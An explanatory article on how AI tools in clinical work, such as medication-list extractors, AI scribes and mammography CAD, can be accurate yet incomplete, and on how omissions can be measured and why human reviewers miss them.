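# Human review of AI output that is accurate but incomplete: checking for what is missing in clinical work

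## What it means for a tool's list to be reliable but incomplete

Software now prepares a good deal of what clinicians read. Some programs search a patient's records and list the medications that changed, some draft a note from a recorded consultation, and some mark places on a medical image that might be cancer. A clinician usually reviews the result before anyone acts on it. The result may contain something false or lack something that belongs there. A program that rarely includes anything false can still leave out a great deal, and a reviewer who checks only what is on the screen will then find little wrong.

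### Precision, recall and an invented example

The *source* is the material the tool worked from, such as an image, a transcript or a patient record. A *wrong entry* is an item in the output that is false or that the source does not support. (In text from a large language model, or LLM, the usual word is "hallucination".) An *omission* is an item that belongs in the output and is absent from it. Two ratios describe how a tool does on each:

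- precision = correct entries ÷ (correct entries + wrong entries)
- recall = correct entries ÷ (correct entries + omissions)

Medicine calls recall *sensitivity*. Omissions appear nowhere in the formula for precision, so no precision figure, however high, carries any information about them.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 discharge records, which together contain 1,000 medication changes (drugs started, stopped or given at a new dose). A tool lists 816 changes, of which 800 are correct. A reviewer then checks every entry on the list against the records and makes no mistakes.

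| | Before review | After perfect checking of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entries | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong entries | 16 | 0 |
| Omissions | 200 | 200 |
| Precision | 98% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |

The reviewer has removed 16 of the 216 errors. The other 200, or 93%, are omissions, which remain even though the list now looks flawless. The reviewer would have seen the same 816 entries if the records held 820 true changes, which would make recall 98%, or 4,000, which would make it 20%.

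Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested a search system holding just under 40,000 documents for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. Paralegals refined each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The researchers then sampled documents the searches had not returned and had the lawyers judge them blind. Average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%, which is an upper bound because the samples covered only the parts of the collection that looked most promising. At least seven of the 40 scored searches had perfect precision but recall below 20%. While searching, the lawyers had seen only the documents the system returned, most of which were relevant.

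The reviewer in the invented example was doing *verification*, which means checking whether each entry the tool gave is correct. *Completeness checking* means searching the source for items the tool should have given but did not. Verification starts from an entry the reviewer can look up, and many products help by linking each statement to the passage behind it. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) describe such links as the accepted remedy for hallucinations, though an imperfect one because users often do not follow them. They see no equivalent for omissions and argue that the only complete remedy is to read the full record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Clinicians may not be thinking about omissions at all. Of eight whom Roberts had interviewed for a separate study, all raised hallucinations as a concern,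 and none had given serious thought to omissions before the interviewer brought them up.

### Lists, notes and marks on images

*Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* (Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real counterpart to the invented example, an LLM used to find the reasons why patients had stopped taking statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs). A medical expert upheld 96 of 100 sampled reasons. An expert also read 100 notes in which the model had found no reason, and two of them contained one. Extrapolating to the whole set gives an estimated recall of 82%, with a confidence interval from 57% to 97%. The interval is wide because it rests on two missed cases, so the resemblance to the invented tool is only suggestive.

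Omissions are harder to define in a drafted note or summary than in a list of medication changes. Every medication change belongs on the list, but a summary is supposed to leave out most of the record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges separately whether a sentence in the source is salient, meaning that a clinician would have put its content in the summary, and whether the summary covers it. A salient sentence that the summary doesn't cover is an omission. The paper also cites a clinician review of 147 AI chart summaries that flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

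Not every product has this profile. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Omissions made up 23.1% of the failures they verified, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits. The wrong entries included invented patient identities and physical examinations that supposedly took place over the telephone. Part of the gap between audits probably comes from how each team counted errors. When Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing instruction, the share of candidate errors they confirmed moved from 9.3% to 79.0%. Anyone designing a review needs to know which errors their product makes before deciding what reviewers should look for.

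Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on an image, such as a mammogram, and a human reader decides what to do about them. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two ways for such a tool to miss a cancer. It may leave the image unmarked or mark only places where the cancer is not. A reader who sees a mark in the wrong place has something to examine and reject, and may not realise that the tool has missed anything.

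Much of the best evidence on how people respond to a tool's omissions comes from older CAD, which had nearly the opposite profile, with few omissions and many false marks. The system that Alberdi and colleagues studied had shown a sensitivity of around 90% in earlier evaluations, with an average of 2.06 prompts per case. If 10 of 1,000 screened women had cancer, the software would place about 2,060 marks at those rates and find nine of the cancers. Even if each of those nine drew two correct marks, more than 99% of the marks would be false. Readers of such output get used to dismissing marks, whereas someone working from a list that is 98% correct gets used to accepting entries. Readers' behavior where the tool has marked nothing probably carries over to newer tools, but habits learned from hundreds of false prompts may not.

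### How a tool comes to leave things out

Many extraction tools give each candidate item a confidence score and list only those above a cut-off. A strict cut-off excludes wrong entries but also some true ones. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of reports on clot removal in stroke patients, suggests scoring each generated statement and flagging or suppressing those below a threshold. Flagging keeps a statement in front of the reviewer, but suppressing it creates an omission if it was true.

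Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the developer of the invented medication tool lowers it, the tool might list 1,150 changes, of which 920 are right. Precision drops to 80% and recall rises to 92%. By a simple count the output is worse than before, with 310 errors (230 wrong entries and 80 omissions) instead of 216. After perfect verification it is much better, with 80 errors instead of 200, but reviewers have 334 more entries to check. Real reviewers will also miss some of the 230 wrong entries, so the gain in practice would be smaller, and people may stop using the tool if one-fifth of its list is wrong.

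*AI-assisted literature mining of perovskite ink formulations*, a materials-science project, reports rough estimates that show a similar trade-off between precision and recall. A pattern-matching program extracted 68 records from published papers at about 22% precision and 67% recall. Keeping only the 32 high-scoring records raised precision to about 50% but lowered recall to about 50%. An LLM restricted to its high-confidence records did better on both measures, with about 65% precision and 74% recall. The trade-off therefore applies when one tool's cut-off changes, but a more capable tool can improve both measures.

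Instructions not to guess can have much the same effect as a strict cut-off. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote from 25 primary-care consultations under different prompts. One prompt warned that every decision was life or death and told the model, in capitals, not to add anything absent from the transcript. The notes from this prompt had 9 hallucinations and 138 omissions. The prohibition may not explain the omissions by itself, because a later prompt kept it and had only 84. That prompt also asked for high detail, all important negative findings (no fever, for instance) and an explicit "unknown" where the status of a problem was missing. Major hallucinations, those that could change diagnosis or treatment, fell from 4 to 1. Compared with the team's original prompt,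 the later one reduced omissions but slightly increased hallucinations. Changes in wording can apparently reduce both kinds of error, or reduce one while increasing the other.

Training can also make a model cautious. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning (2025)*, two annotators rated the biographies a small model wrote after training meant to make it more factual as vaguer than the baseline model's. A model can make fewer errors by saying less. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, which used intensive-care records and older models, found no hallucinations from ChatGPT or Llama 2 and four from GPT-4, but ChatGPT and Llama 2 also stated fewer facts.

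Even current models leave out more when asked to be brief. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five general-purpose assistants 100 everyday questions, each with two or three critical points that a good answer had to include. Adding one stored line saying that the user prefers short, simple answers made all five assistants omit critical points more often. The share of answers missing at least one rose from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. These were not clinical notes, but "be concise" is a common instruction in clinical prompts, and both of the prompts from Asgari and colleagues described above include a version of it.

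Some items are missing because the tool never received them. The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested had no access to a patient record, so an allergy that nobody mentioned aloud could not appear in the note. Šuvalov and colleagues searched only the case-history sections written within a year of the last purchase of the drug. Whether such a gap counts as an omission depends on which source the output is checked against. The scribe's note may be complete when checked against the transcript, but the next doctor to prescribe for that patient will still not see the allergy.

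Long sources also cause omissions, because a full patient record often does not fit into a single LLM call and a search step must first pick out the passages that look relevant. Roberts and colleagues point out that an item can be lost either because the search missed it or because the model received it and left it out. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested for the second kind of loss by asking older open-weight models to list the active medications of 200 synthetic patients, with every active drug present in the input. Precision exceeded recall in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data format that gave usable output, and equalled it in the other. One 7-billion-parameter model, given the data as a table, reached a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.83. Smaller models plateaued at roughly 7 to 10 active drugs, so their omissions mostly affected the patients taking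 the most medicines. The largest model tested reached 1.00 and 0.99 with its best format, so a model's output can be both reliable and nearly complete when the list is short and well defined.

Important omissions are more likely when the tool must compress its source. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had one model summarise five sets of medical documents. Where the summary was a little over half the length of the source, 9% to 11% of source sentences were important and missing. Where the source was roughly 7 to 13 times as long as the summary, 44% to 61% were. The rate of unsupported sentences stayed between 4% and 9% throughout, so someone who judged the summaries by that rate alone would have noticed almost none of the increase in omissions. Compression cannot be the whole explanation, because the document sets differ in more than length and, within the longer ones, the omission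 rate did not rise steadily with compression.

### The other meaning of "omission error"

Research on how people work with automation uses a confusingly similar term, *omission error*. This research starts from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a tool's output, or lack of output, instead of searching and judging for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which a person makes an omission error by failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A *commission error* is following the aid when it is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* uses the terms the same way, so a prescriber who overlooks a dangerous prescription when no alert appears makes an omission error.

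An omission is a relevant item that the tool leaves out of its list, and an omission error occurs when the person reviewing the list fails to catch it. If the medication tool leaves out a stopped anticoagulant and the pharmacist finds it in the record, there was an omission but no omission error. The *catch rate*, the share of the tool's omissions that a human reviewer finds, links the two.

### Where the effort should go

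In the invented example, a reviewer who verifies entries checks 51 for each wrong one. A reviewer who reads the records from scratch passes about one omission every five records. If that reviewer caught every omission, reading would find more errors per hour than verification as long as reading a record took less than about ten times as long as checking an entry. If the reviewer caught only half the omissions, the limit would fall to about five times, and many discharge records take longer than that.

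Doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues rated 44% of hallucinations as major errors, against 16.7% of omissions, which is a reason to keep verifying the tool's entries. But omissions were so much more common that they still accounted for 286 major errors, against 84 for hallucinations. Checking only the entries would leave most of those 286 in place, while rereading everything would make the tool pointless. Designers therefore have to decide where reviewers should direct their limited effort when most of the remaining errors are things missing from the tool's output.

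## Measuring how much the tool leaves out

A hospital using the hypothetical medication tool would probably log whether reviewers accepted, corrected or deleted each entry. Within a few months it could use the log to calculate precision very exactly, but not recall, because the log would not include medication changes that both the tool and the reviewer missed. Entries that reviewers add by hand help a little, but they give only a minimum count of the tool's omissions, since nobody knows how many more the reviewers missed.

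Records of edits have the same weakness. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians trying an AI scribe. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the typical draft and left 15% of drafts unchanged. An unchanged draft may be complete, or the physician may have failed to notice what was missing, and the edit count is zero either way. The edit count also depends heavily on who is editing. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

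Quality ratings can't substitute for measuring omissions. Evaluators in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found deleted words or omissions in the output of all six products they compared, yet rated every product's notes good or excellent. HealthDay (2026) reported a blinded comparison in which 11 AI scribes scored below human note-takers, with the largest deficit in thoroughness (1.23 points on a five-point scale). That deficit suggests the AI notes left things out, but nobody can calculate recall from it.

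### Correcting for what nobody checked

Researchers who study medical tests call this problem *partial verification bias*. It arises when patients with a positive result have the definitive test but most patients with a negative result do not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the initial test's sensitivity then looks too high because few of its misses are found.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The standard correction, from the statisticians Begg and Greenes, scales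 each group up to its full size:

- cancers among the 100 abnormal scans ≈ 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67
- cancers among the 400 normal scans ≈ 400 × 5/40 = 50
- corrected sensitivity ≈ 67 ÷ (67 + 50) ≈ 57%

The same arithmetic works for the medication tool. A passage that produced an entry corresponds to an abnormal scan, and reading a passage to see what it contains corresponds to a biopsy. In ordinary review, reviewers don't read the passages that produced no entry, which is equivalent to doing no biopsies on people with normal scans. The second line is then zero divided by zero, so the correction can't be calculated.

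The correction also works only if the 40 people are typical of the 400, so someone has to choose the passages at random. Clinicians who reopen a record usually do so because something seemed wrong, and scaling up from those records would exaggerate the omissions.

Even then, the estimate can depend on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The researchers had seen no false negatives, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

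### Reading whole records

The most direct way to measure recall is to pick records at random and have someone read each from start to finish without seeing the tool's list. Suppose a pharmacist does this for 100 records, finds 100 medication changes, and then sees that the tool had listed 80 of them. The estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 250 true changes. Records with no medication changes don't help narrow it, because its width depends on how many true changes the sample contains.

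This interval is too narrow if omissions cluster. If the 100 changes sit in 20 of the records, five in each, and the tool either gets all five or misses all five, the pharmacist has only 20 independent observations. The interval then widens to about 58% to 92%. Real clustering is rarely so extreme, but it can be strong. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, had ChatGPT-4 write up 14 simulated consultations three times each. The number of errors, mostly omissions, ranged from 5.7 in the best case to 64.7 in the worst. The usual remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole records instead of single items.

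### Sampling the passages with no entry

Sampling only the passages from which the tool extracted nothing is faster than reading whole records, but when omissions are rare, a small sample can easily contain none. Suppose the 1,000 invented records contain 50,000 such passages, and the 200 omissions are in 200 of them, a rate of 0.4%. Someone who reads 100 of these passages at random has about a two in three chance of finding no omission (0.996^100 ≈ 0.67).

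If reviewers read 100 passages and find no omissions, the true omission rate could still be as high as about 3%. In this example, that would mean 1,500 omissions and a recall of 35%. Even the correct rate, 0.4% of passages, is easy to misread as negligible, although it means the tool missed 200 changes and found 800.

A reviewer who read 5,000 of the passages would find about 20 omissions and estimate recall at between 72% and 87%. That estimate is hardly better than the pharmacist's and takes the same amount of reading, because 100 whole records contain about 5,000 of these passages. Sampling scattered passages avoids the clustering problem, but a passage can be hard to judge out of context.

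Knowing where omissions are likely to be saves the most reading. If 5,000 of the passages mention a drug and 190 of the 200 omissions are among them, a reviewer who reads 500 of those will find about 19. The other 45,000 passages are harder to check, because they could contain as many as 270 omissions even if a sample of 500 contained none.

### Comparing two independent searches

So far the human reader has found everything. Real readers don't, and *capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to count animals, allows for that. Two searchers go through the same records independently, and the overlap between their lists indicates how much both of them missed:

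- estimated total = (items the tool found × items the human found) ÷ items both found

Suppose the tool finds 80 changes, the human finds 85, and 68 are on both lists. The human found 68 of the tool's 80, or 85%. If the human also found 85% of all the changes, the total is 85 / 0.85 = 100. The tool's recall is then 80%, and three changes are on neither list.

The method overestimates the tool's recall when both searchers find the easy items and miss the hard ones. If the overlap were 74, the formula would give a total of 92 and a recall of 87% for the tool. With a true total of 100, nine changes would be on neither list, but the formula would give only one. A reader who sees the tool's list before starting will cause the same kind of error, because their agreement with the tool is then little evidence of what else is in the record.

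Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, published counts that make it possible to try this out. The material was not clinical. A review lead, a team of four students and several LLM runs each sorted the same 1,131 research abstracts, looking for studies of what people's gaze means to others. After reading full texts, the lead judged 316 records eligible. Applying the formula to pairs of searches gives these totals:

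| Pair of searches | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review lead and student team | 212 | 310 | 321 |
| Review lead and ChatGPT 5.4 | 216 | 307 | 317 |
| Student team and ChatGPT 5.4 | 225 | 296 | 302 |
| Two identical runs of ChatGPT 5.4 | 247 | 276 | 277 |

There were at least 316 eligible records, so any lower estimate is too low. Comparing two runs of one model gave by far the worst estimate. Their overlap implies that together they missed about one record, but they missed at least 40. A second run of the same tool is therefore nearly useless for estimating how much was missed. Pairing the model with human reviewers worked better, but the estimate was still too low when the reviewers were the student team.

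### What every reviewer missed

The 316 is a minimum because the researchers retrieved a full text only if at least one of four searches (the two human ones and two LLM runs) had kept the record. All four dropped the same 209 records, so nobody read those papers in full and none of them could count as eligible. The best searches in the study had a recall of 82% to 84%, measured only against what the four searches had found between them.

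A later LLM run kept 13 of the 209. The researchers reread those abstracts and judged 11 to be clearly irrelevant and two to be worth a full reading, but by then it was too late to change the results. More reviewers would have left fewer records unexamined, but wouldn't have shown how many of the remaining ones were relevant. Reading a random sample of the 209 would have provided an estimate. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the Begg and Greenes correction for cases where the results of several tests determine who gets verified.

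An answer key made without the tools avoids the problem. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five AI scribes. They scored the notes against lists of key elements that two clinical experts had already drawn up from the recordings. On average, 4.3% of the elements in a case were missing or garbled in all five notes. A key made by pooling those notes would have had no correct version of these elements.

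Hospitals already have a clinician-written note for most visits, but it makes a poor answer key for measuring what an AI scribe leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with the transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger dataset, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. A scribe scored against these notes would not be penalized for omitting facts that the clinician also omitted. The team had to build its key from the transcripts instead, and it needed people for part of the checking because LLM judges (models asked to check another model's output) were little better than chance at noticing omissions.

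### What counts as an omission

A key also needs a rule for what belongs in it, and researchers have chosen different ones. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, counted an omission when a scribe left out "key information". Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether the draft lacked anything they would have included. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, relied on what two emergency medicine residents thought relevant. Kernberg and colleagues fixed a list of elements in advance, and Anderson and colleagues later reused their cases and scoring lists. A fixed list lets a team calculate what share of the relevant facts was omitted, while the other rules only let it count omissions.

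The omission count also depends on where in the note a fact has to appear. If a penicillin allergy appears in the history but the allergy section is blank, some annotation schemes record an omission and others don't. In their scribe census, Fox and colleagues looked again at 40 suspected omissions that their reviewing models had rejected, and found that 10 had been rejected because the fact appeared somewhere else in the note.

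Clinicians also disagree on such questions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The census of three AI scribes

That census shows how much an error count can depend on the rule for reviewing errors. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded, simulated or specially written consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An LLM checked every note 12 times, looking for one particular kind of error in 11 of the passes and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, with a third to break ties. This left 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one of them.

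For a fifth of the notes, the researchers repeated the review with one of the same models and the same evidence but a different instruction. The original, strict instruction was to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. This change raised the share of suspected errors that were upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one upheld error from 28% to 97%.

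Two clinicians checked samples of the errors without knowing which ones the models had upheld. They agreed with 32 of the 33 upheld errors, but also judged all 13 rejected errors to be real. This suggests that the 31.3% figure is nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the top. The evidence is weak, though, because clinicians who accepted 45 of 46 errors may simply be inclined to accept whatever has been flagged.

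The research team builds commercial evaluation tools at a company called Composo, and the lead author did most of the blind checking. The conclusion that buyers should ask how a vendor measured its error rate suits that business. But the team has released its prompts, verdicts and code for others to rerun, and says it used none of its commercial products in the measurement.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits, and the reviewing instruction can't explain most of that gap. The share was 28.2% under the lenient instruction, and would have been 31.1% if the reviewers had accepted every suspected error in the sample. The rest of the gap must come from an earlier stage or from the scribes and consultations. A likely cause is that only one of the 11 targeted searches looked for omissions, whereas someone ticking off a list of key facts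 will mostly find missing facts.

### Reading published omission rates

The main audits report omissions as a share of at least three different things.

| Audit | What the team examined | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 notes on primary-care consultations | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 drafts from two scribes | 83% and 54% of errors |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 ChatGPT-4 notes on 14 consultations | 86.3% of errors |
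| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes on the same 14 consultations | 76.3% of errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts, rated by the physicians who saw the patients | in 18% of notes |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 GPT-4 emergency department summaries | in 47% of summaries |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from three scribes | 23.1% of errors, in 15.4% of notes |

None of these figures measures recall, and the share of errors that are omissions can be especially misleading. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used vision as well as audio recorded simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, 10 of them by omission. Omissions made up 22% of its errors, almost the same share as in the census, but it left out only 0.5% of the data. Anderson and colleagues also measured omissions as a share of what should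 have been recorded, which is the figure a buyer could use. They found that the five scribes left out between 13% and 34% of the key elements.

The 3.45% from Asgari and colleagues looks much smaller than the others for a similar reason. It is a share of all the sentences in the consultation, including the many greetings, repetitions and bits of small talk that nobody would put in a note. Omissions would make up a larger share of the sentences that did belong in the note.

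The number of omissions found per note depends on how long the notes are and how carefully reviewers check them. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians typically rated a draft from memory about four hours after the visit, so they may have forgotten some of what the AI scribe left out.

### What to record before choosing a workflow

A single recall figure is too coarse to design a review around. Recall should at least be measured separately for each type of item, on the hospital's own product, because patterns differ. In the study by Kernberg and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 did best on examination findings, vital signs and test results, with a median of 87% of elements correct, against 64% for the history of the illness. Williams and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 omitted physical examination findings more often than anything else, in 20 of its 100 emergency summaries. In the census,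 one group of 53 errors, all from the same product, consisted of diagnoses that the clinician had stated aloud but were missing from the note.

Omissions vary in severity, so severity needs its own column. TechTarget reported an evaluation of AI discharge summaries in which physicians flagged omissions in 25% of them but rated 88% as having no potential for harm. Anderson and colleagues, however, identified 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death, nine of which involved omissions. Two of the scribes left out an aspirin allergy that a pregnant patient had reported. The grades should follow a written scale. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same facts without one, agreement was barely above chance (0.18). With a written scale, it was 0.66, although the two tests used different models and facts.

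The third thing to record is how omissions are spread across patients. A recall of 80% could mean that most records lack an item or two, or that a fifth of patients have every item missing. The median note in the census had no upheld errors and the worst had 18. Evaluators can easily report the share of records with at least one omission, and the largest number in any one record, alongside recall. If a few long or complicated records account for most of the omissions, someone can read those in full, but this won't help much if the omissions are thinly spread.

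Running the tool more than once on the same records is also worthwhile. In the study by Kernberg and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 wrote three notes from each transcript, and nearly 30% of the elements were correct in only one or two of the three. One run can give a fair estimate of average recall, but the next run may leave out different facts. Measuring how many of the missing facts a reviewer would catch requires a separate test with seeded omissions, which are items deliberately removed from the output.

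## Why looking for gaps is a different mental task from checking entries

A pharmacist who verifies the invented medication list starts each check with a drug and a claim about it, such as that warfarin was stopped. The pharmacist looks it up, decides whether it is correct, and is done at the end of the list. Checking for omissions is less orderly because the pharmacist must first think of a candidate or come across one in the record, and can nearly always read another page. Failure is also harder to notice. Someone who skips an entry can see which one, but someone who overlooks a stopped drug ends up with the same list, and much the same impression of it, as someone who searched when nothing was missing.

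### Judging an item and producing one

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the difference formally. Suppose a reviewer can ask an infallible adviser whether any item the reviewer can name belongs on the list. Asking about each entry once will expose every wrong entry. But suppose there are two possible records, one for which the list is complete and one in which the patient also stopped an anticoagulant. Questions about the listed entries get the same answers for both records. The reviewer can tell them apart only by asking about the anticoagulant, and thinking to ask about it means having already found the missing item. The reviewer can't prove that the list is complete without asking about everything that is not on it.

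This applies to people as much as to software, but the result is narrower than it may sound. As Chen and colleagues point out, a reviewer can still notice that something is missing, but can't certify that nothing is. The result also assumes that the reviewer has too little time to ask about everything and has no independent count to compare with. A patient record is finite, so somebody with enough time could read all of it. And if a discharge letter mentions five medication changes and the list has four, the pharmacist knows that one is missing, though not which.

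The same team measured how much harder it is for language models, rather than people, to produce items than to judge them. In one test, a model saw a list of whole numbers and a rule, such as being even or being greater than 50. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, got a perfect score when asked about one number at a time. When asked to write out all the numbers that fitted the rule, it scored 0.70 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 on a similar listing task with words, and 0.98 once it could reason before answering, probably because it then checked each word against the rule in turn.

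The test most like clinical review used 240 word meanings, each with a list of the words that can express it. The researchers added two wrong words to one copy of each list, deleted two correct words from another, and left a third unchanged. They then asked models to correct the lists.

| Model | Added words caught | Deleted words restored | Words added to each untouched list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
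| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught planted additions six to seven times as often as planted deletions. The largest one restored more of the deleted words, but it also proposed far more words for lists that needed none. (Some of those may have been genuine synonyms, since the dictionary used as the reference is incomplete.)

The gap between catching additions and catching deletions was much smaller when the reviewer had less to search. In a second version, GPT-5.1 saw all 15 candidate words and a mechanical rule, so it could find a deletion by checking each of the 15. It caught 94% of the additions and restored 64% of the deletions. But it also added words to 54% of the lists that were already complete, and after subtracting such false alarms, the researchers could not distinguish its success with deletions from zero. That correction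 seems harsh, because adding any word to a complete list is easier than naming the particular word that was removed.

The subtraction is therefore probably too severe. Without it, GPT-5.1 was about 1.5 times as good at catching additions as at restoring deletions, a much smaller gap than six or seven to one.

### Rare items are easy to miss

Most of the evidence on people comes from visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage, with no time limit. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, as Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this increase in misses as targets become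 rarer the *low-prevalence effect*.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with a visible cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each added case went to one of 14 radiologists, who together missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of the radiologists later each read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

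The clinic and the laboratory session differed in more than the number of cancers. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and their decisions would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, and that running the whole comparison in one setting is impractical. Radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory study in which 1% of cases had cancer would need thousands of normal cases. The result is not conclusive, but it fits the laboratory pattern well. Researchers have also found the effect in newly trained airport screeners and, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, in drivers looking for road hazards.

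There is less agreement about the cause. Kunar describes a model in which people stop searching sooner when targets are rare and also want stronger evidence before reporting one. Eye-tracking supports the claim about early stopping, since people searching for rare targets make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target. The claim about stronger evidence fits the tendency for false alarms to fall as misses rise. Some researchers blamed people pressing the "absent" key out of habit, but the effect persisted in studies that removed such slips. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes that early stopping explains the effect in searches of moving displays. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention, based on a study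 of 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets.

The cause matters for fixing the problem, because telling reviewers to read further won't help those who read the right passage while thinking about something else. Wolfe's laboratory tried several remedies, mostly with images of luggage, and most failed. Brief practice with many targets and full feedback, given before the search for rare targets, did seem to help.

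How often each kind of target appears also matters. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a tool could omit something from one record in five, but omit the fact that an anticoagulant was stopped from only one in several thousand. If reviewers of text behave like the players, they would be worst at noticing the rarest kinds of omission.

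### When something has already turned up

A radiologist who finds one abnormality on an image can be less likely to report a second than if the second had been there alone. This is traditionally called "satisfaction of search", from the theory that readers stop looking because the first find satisfies them. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that early stopping accounts for only some of these errors, which is why some researchers prefer the neutral term *subsequent search misses*. Remembering the first target may use up attention needed to find the next. The first target can also bias the search. In experiments where people looked for the letter T among Ls, finding a light-coloured T made them less likely to find a dark one.

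What people expect to find has a similar influence. In another experiment that Wolfe describes, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. The researchers had inserted a large, black image of a gorilla into one of the scans, and four of the radiologists reported it.

People seem especially likely to miss rare items when they are told only broadly what to look for. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for particular objects and, at the same time, for anything belonging to certain categories. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the particular objects. The difference disappeared when category targets were four times as common as the particular objects. A reviewer told to "check that nothing important is missing" is searching for about as broad a category as possible, and the things in it are usually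 rare.

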